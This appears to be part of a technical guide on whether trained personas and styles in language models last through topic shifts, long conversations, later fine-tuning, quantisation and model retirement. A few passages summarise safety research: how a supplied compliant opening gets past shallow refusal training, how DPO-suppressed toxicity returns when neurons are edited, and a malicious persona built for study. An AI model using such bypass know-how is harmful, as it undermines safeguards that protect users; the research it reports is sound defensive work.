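The project can't show that any of these styles always causes a particular loss. The model was tiny, the win rates come from only 50 prompts, and the chosen and rejected responses differed in source as well as style.

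## How well a trained style lasts

A model can pass every test before release and still lose its style later. Four kinds of change can cause this, and each needs its own test:

| What changes | How to test the style |
|---|---|
| The topic | Ask about subjects that the training pairs left out |
| The conversation | Continue for many turns, begin in the old style, or ask the model to change its manner |
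| The weights | Repeat the original tests after further training, merging or compression |
| The underlying model | Run the same tests on the replacement |

### Training a persona in two stages

Maiya and colleagues ran the closest study of how long a style lasts, a persona experiment using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The 11 personas include sarcastic, nonchalant, poetic and "loving" assistants and, for safety research, a malicious one. Each persona begins as a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".

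The first stage is DPO. The chosen responses come from a teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, with the list in its system prompt, and the rejected ones are the untrained model's ordinary replies. Some prompts come from a general instruction dataset, and others are new and meant to bring out each trait. The new prompts greatly reduced the data needed.

The second stage is one pass of SFT on 12,000 texts that the DPO-trained model writes in character. Of these, 10,000 are answers to ten requests to describe itself, such as one for a long Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 are ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues wanted this stage to add details that are not in the model's list of traits. For example, the nonchalant Llama wrote in its biography that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

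### When a user asks the model to drop the role

To test the personas, the researchers used 500 prompts from a dataset not used in training. They added one of eight instructions to each prompt, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" or "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style". A classifier then predicted from each reply which of the 11 personas the model had. The researchers compared the trained models with models that got their persona from a system prompt or activation steering instead of training.

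Personas set by system prompts were especially fragile, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Its strength also had to be tuned by hand, to 0.7 for Llama and 525 for Gemma. Training preserved the personas best on average across the three models, and adding the second stage worked better than DPO alone.

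A persistent style can be a problem in a product. If a bank's customer asks for a neutral tone and the model keeps joking, it has failed to follow a reasonable instruction. The developer has to decide which requests should override the trained style and include preference pairs in which the chosen response follows them.

The test also shows that the personas carried over to new prompts, but not how much weaker they became on unfamiliar topics. A developer can measure that by leaving whole topics out of the training pairs. If friendliness rises by 0.6 points on the trained topics and 0.3 on the omitted ones, half the gain carried over. Adding pairs on a few new topics should then help more than adding pairs on the old ones.

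### After a reply in the old style

One reply in the wrong style makes another more likely, because it becomes part of the model's input. Maiya and colleagues tested this by having the original model answer a question and the trained model respond to the follow-up "Tell me more". The table shows the classifier's F1 scores for recognising the persona in the second reply. Guessing among the 11 personas would score about 0.09.

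| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO alone kept most replies in character, but the second stage clearly helped, though it is uncertain why. Each DPO example had one prompt and one response, while the second stage included ten-turn conversations, so the models may have benefited from practice with several turns. Training on millions more tokens written in character may also have helped. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the second-stage texts to find out what matters.

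An LLM judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also rated the fully trained models more coherent than the DPO-only versions in 75% to 88% of comparisons. GLM 4.5 Air had written the chosen responses for DPO, so it may favour text that resembles its own.

### Longer conversations

Small lapses in style can build up over a long conversation, which a test with one follow-up question may not show. Suppose that 2% of first replies are out of style. Each later reply is out of style 2% of the time if the previous reply was in style, and 80% of the time if it wasn't. By the tenth turn, about 8% of replies are out of style, four times the rate that a single-turn test would find.

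*THEATRON* (2026) is a benchmark for whether personas persist over long series of decisions. In one experiment, SFT on 2,202 samples changed which actions Qwen3-8B preferred but did not consistently remove instability. This is a reason for caution about trained styles too, although the experiment tested decisions instead of tone and did not use DPO.

A developer can script 20-turn conversations and score the replies at turns 1, 5, 10 and 20. In some scripts, the user should write in the opposite register, since models tend to imitate their users. If the style fades, the developer can fix this by adding preference pairs whose earlier turns contain replies in the old style and whose chosen response returns to the new one. OpenAI's DPO service trains only on the last reply in each example, which is enough for these pairs.

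### The "loving" persona on standard benchmarks

A lasting style is a drawback if training it also does lasting damage to the model. Maiya and colleagues tested the "loving" persona, which validates feelings and offers gentle support, on five benchmarks after both stages of training. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
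| TruthfulQA | 45.9 → 45.4 | 54.7 → 47.4 | 43.9 → 46.6 |
| WinoGrande | 72.6 → 71.6 | 59.5 → 70.0 | 61.2 → 64.6 |
| HellaSwag | 60.8 → 58.6 | 59.2 → 59.3 | 50.1 → 55.4 |
| ARC Challenge | 59.2 → 58.4 | 59.0 → 60.5 | 59.0 → 57.2 |
| MMLU | 67.4 → 65.3 | 74.1 → 74.4 | 60.6 → 59.2 |

Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell by 7.3 points with the warm persona, a drop too large to put down to chance. Maiya and colleagues overlook this when they conclude that only the malicious persona caused notable losses. Warmth is probably not the cause, because Qwen also lost 6.8 points with a persona that tells people hard truths. Qwen's gain of 10.5 points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, is equally hard to explain by tone.

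These benchmarks compare the probabilities that a model gives to ready-made answers, so they do not test its written replies.

The researchers also list model size as a limit, since all three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. They call for human raters because the classifiers and LLM judges may introduce bias and circularity, and they consider their benchmarks only an initial check. They did not train the finished model on a new task in any of their tests.

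### Later training in the opposite direction

Direct tests of whether a DPO-trained tone survives later training are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from models trained with SFT to write positive text.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on a larger number of positive reviews started out more positive, but they lost their positivity faster and ended up more negative than the others. Positivity fell quickly at first, then levelled off. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models lost it faster at first.

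One explanation is that a model best retains what it learned from the most data. In this theory, if the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than a later dataset, a small disturbance worsens the model's fit to the later dataset about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Style datasets are tiny compared with pretraining data, so a trained style should be easy to lose. The result depends on simplifying assumptions about how the data is distributed.

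In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) also reversed earlier training with SFT. Models that had learned safe or harmful behaviour returned quickly to their starting level, however long the first training had lasted. In another experiment, they varied the safety data from responses that followed one fixed template to responses in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later data were ordinary instructions unrelated to safety, which is closer to what a developer would use to teach a model a new task.

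Their theory suggests why variety helps. An SFT step raises the probability of the training text and lowers the model's current predictions, and the second effect pulls a trained behaviour back. In the simplest case, where each token's score moves independently of the others, the pull is:

pull = −S × C(styled) + (1 − S) × C(other)

S is the share of replies in the trained style. C is the sum of the squared next-token probabilities among replies of each kind, and it measures how concentrated those probabilities are. A negative pull reduces the style.

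Suppose 90% of replies are in the trained style, and the rest begin with one of ten equally likely words, so C(other) is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If every styled reply begins with "Hey", C(styled) is 1 and the pull is −0.89. If the styled replies also begin with one of ten equally likely words, C(styled) falls to 0.1 and the pull to −0.08. The later training data also affects the style, so these numbers do not predict the final result, but they are a reason to vary the greetings and sentence patterns in the chosen responses.

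### Traces that remain

A model that loses a trained style does not return exactly to its earlier state. Huang and colleagues took models whose trained behaviour had fallen back to its original level and trained them on the first dataset again. The longer the first training had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This held for safety, harmful behaviour, and positive and negative sentiment. A developer whose model loses its tone during later training may therefore need only a short repeat of the style training. However, the experiments used SFT, and the researchers leave DPO to future work.

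A tendency can survive a large amount of later training that neither repeats nor opposes it. In OLMo 3 7B, the sycophancy that appeared during DPO persisted through reinforcement learning, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that differences that arose in pretraining remained between four versions of a model after identical SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs.

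Reinforcement learning can also weaken a style. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that training on tasks with checkable answers made models' accuracy less sensitive to the persona in the prompt, but could make them worse at staying in character. Those personas came from prompts rather than training. Part of the evidence also compares different model families, so the cause is less certain than in a controlled experiment.

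Training the style last is safest. If a new task must be trained afterwards, its example responses should already be in the house style, because SFT on thousands of terse answers also trains terseness. Scoring the style at several points during the new training will show whether it needs correction.

Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits, changes a model without further training, as does merging adapters. Suppose DPO raised many weights by 0.001 each and quantisation rounds weights to the nearest 0.01. About nine in ten of those weights will round to the same value as before DPO, and the rest will move by a full 0.01. The average change is still about 0.001, but it is concentrated in a tenth of the weights. The final style test should therefore use the merged or quantised model that customers will get.

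### Small changes inside the model

One proposed explanation for these reversals is that preference training leaves the old behaviour in place and only makes the model avoid it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, a small, older model. They built 24,576 pairs in which the rejected text was toxic and trained the model on them with DPO, which lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

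DPO hardly changed the model's weights. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means no change in direction. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty behind DPO keeps the changes small. Before training, they had found parts of the network that made toxic words more likely. These parts remained after DPO, but small changes spread across earlier layers made the model activate them less. When the researchers made seven of these parts easier to activate, by multiplying the weights that trigger them by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO.

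Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation on four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Reduced activation of the toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network, about half of which pushed towards toxicity. Copying the shifts in four groups of neurons into the original models reproduced most or all of DPO's effect.

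The newer study corrects the account of which neurons matter, but it also found that the weights barely moved. Small changes alone do not prove that a style is fragile. Lee and colleagues reversed the training by deliberately editing parts they had identified, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training on, say, product descriptions to make the same edit. Whether a style lasts depends on whether later training works against it, which cosine similarity does not measure.

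### Is the change only in the first few words?

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) offers another explanation, arguing that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. A model that has begun a refusal tends to complete it, but an attacker can get past the safety training by supplying a compliant opening. The paper proposes a fine-tuning loss that protects the early tokens from change.

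Later work shows that DPO can also change later parts of a response, depending on how the developer runs it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Over the first 128 tokens of unsafe responses, total suppression was about three times as strong with the staged version. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version.

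*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives partial evidence of a different kind. It inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful responses and examined the model's internal state there. Signs that the model had detected the harm became clearer further into the response. But a model can detect harm and still continue, so this does not show that safety training changes later tokens as much as earlier ones.

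Refusal often depends on a reply's first words, but tone may depend on them less. A formal German reply needs the right pronoun throughout, and a concise reply has to stop at the right place. Training could still change only the opening, producing a friendly greeting followed by three stiff paragraphs. To check for this, a developer can supply the first 20 words of a reply in the old style, let the model finish it, and score only the words the model adds.

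### When the underlying model is withdrawn

A style trained into a hosted model disappears when the provider shuts that model down. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and the models behind it on this schedule:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never used fine-tuning can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days lose access to training |
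| October 23, 2026 | GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned versions shut down |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create training jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their fine-tuned versions shut down |

A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 mini in the first days of January will be able to use the fine-tuned model for less than two weeks. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models in the last row, but customers won't be able to train their style into it through self-service after January 6. Some may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep an old model running.

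Microsoft has invited customers to bring their training data to its Foundry platform and fine-tune GPT-4o with their existing OpenAI code. It set March 31, 2026 as the deadline for new fine-tuning customers and plans to retire GPT-4o deployments a year later. Moving gives customers only 11 more weeks, but it shows that training data can remain usable after a platform is gone.

A developer who downloads a model's weights can keep using the model for as long as the hardware and software allow. But a better model will eventually make switching attractive, and the old LoRA adapter will not work with the new model because an adapter stores changes to one particular set of weights.

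The materials behind the style last longer:

| Material | Use with a new model |
|---|---|
| Style rule and prompts | Keep them, and add new topics |
| Chosen responses | Keep those that are still at least as good as the new model's own |
| Rejected responses | Replace most of them with the new model's ordinary replies |
| Test prompts and lists of required facts | Keep them, and score the new model before any training |
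| Trained weights or adapter | Discard them |

Maiya and colleagues' results suggest that training different models on the same materials can give them a similar manner. They measured how strongly each of three models favoured about 150 traits, such as "supportive" or "pedantic". The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the "loving" persona. All three learned from the same teacher and list of traits, but each model generated its own rejected responses.

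The tests also need protecting, because the tools and models they rely on can be shut down. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation dashboard and recommends moving to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool. In the Good Vibes demonstration, the judge was GPT-4.1, which scored replies from GPT-4.1 mini, and both models shut down on the same day. A replacement judge may be stricter or more lenient, so its scores are not comparable with the old ones.

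Before a shutdown, the developer should therefore save the old model's replies to every test prompt, along with any human ratings. A new judge can then score the old and new replies together. The developer should first test the new model with the style rule in its system prompt.
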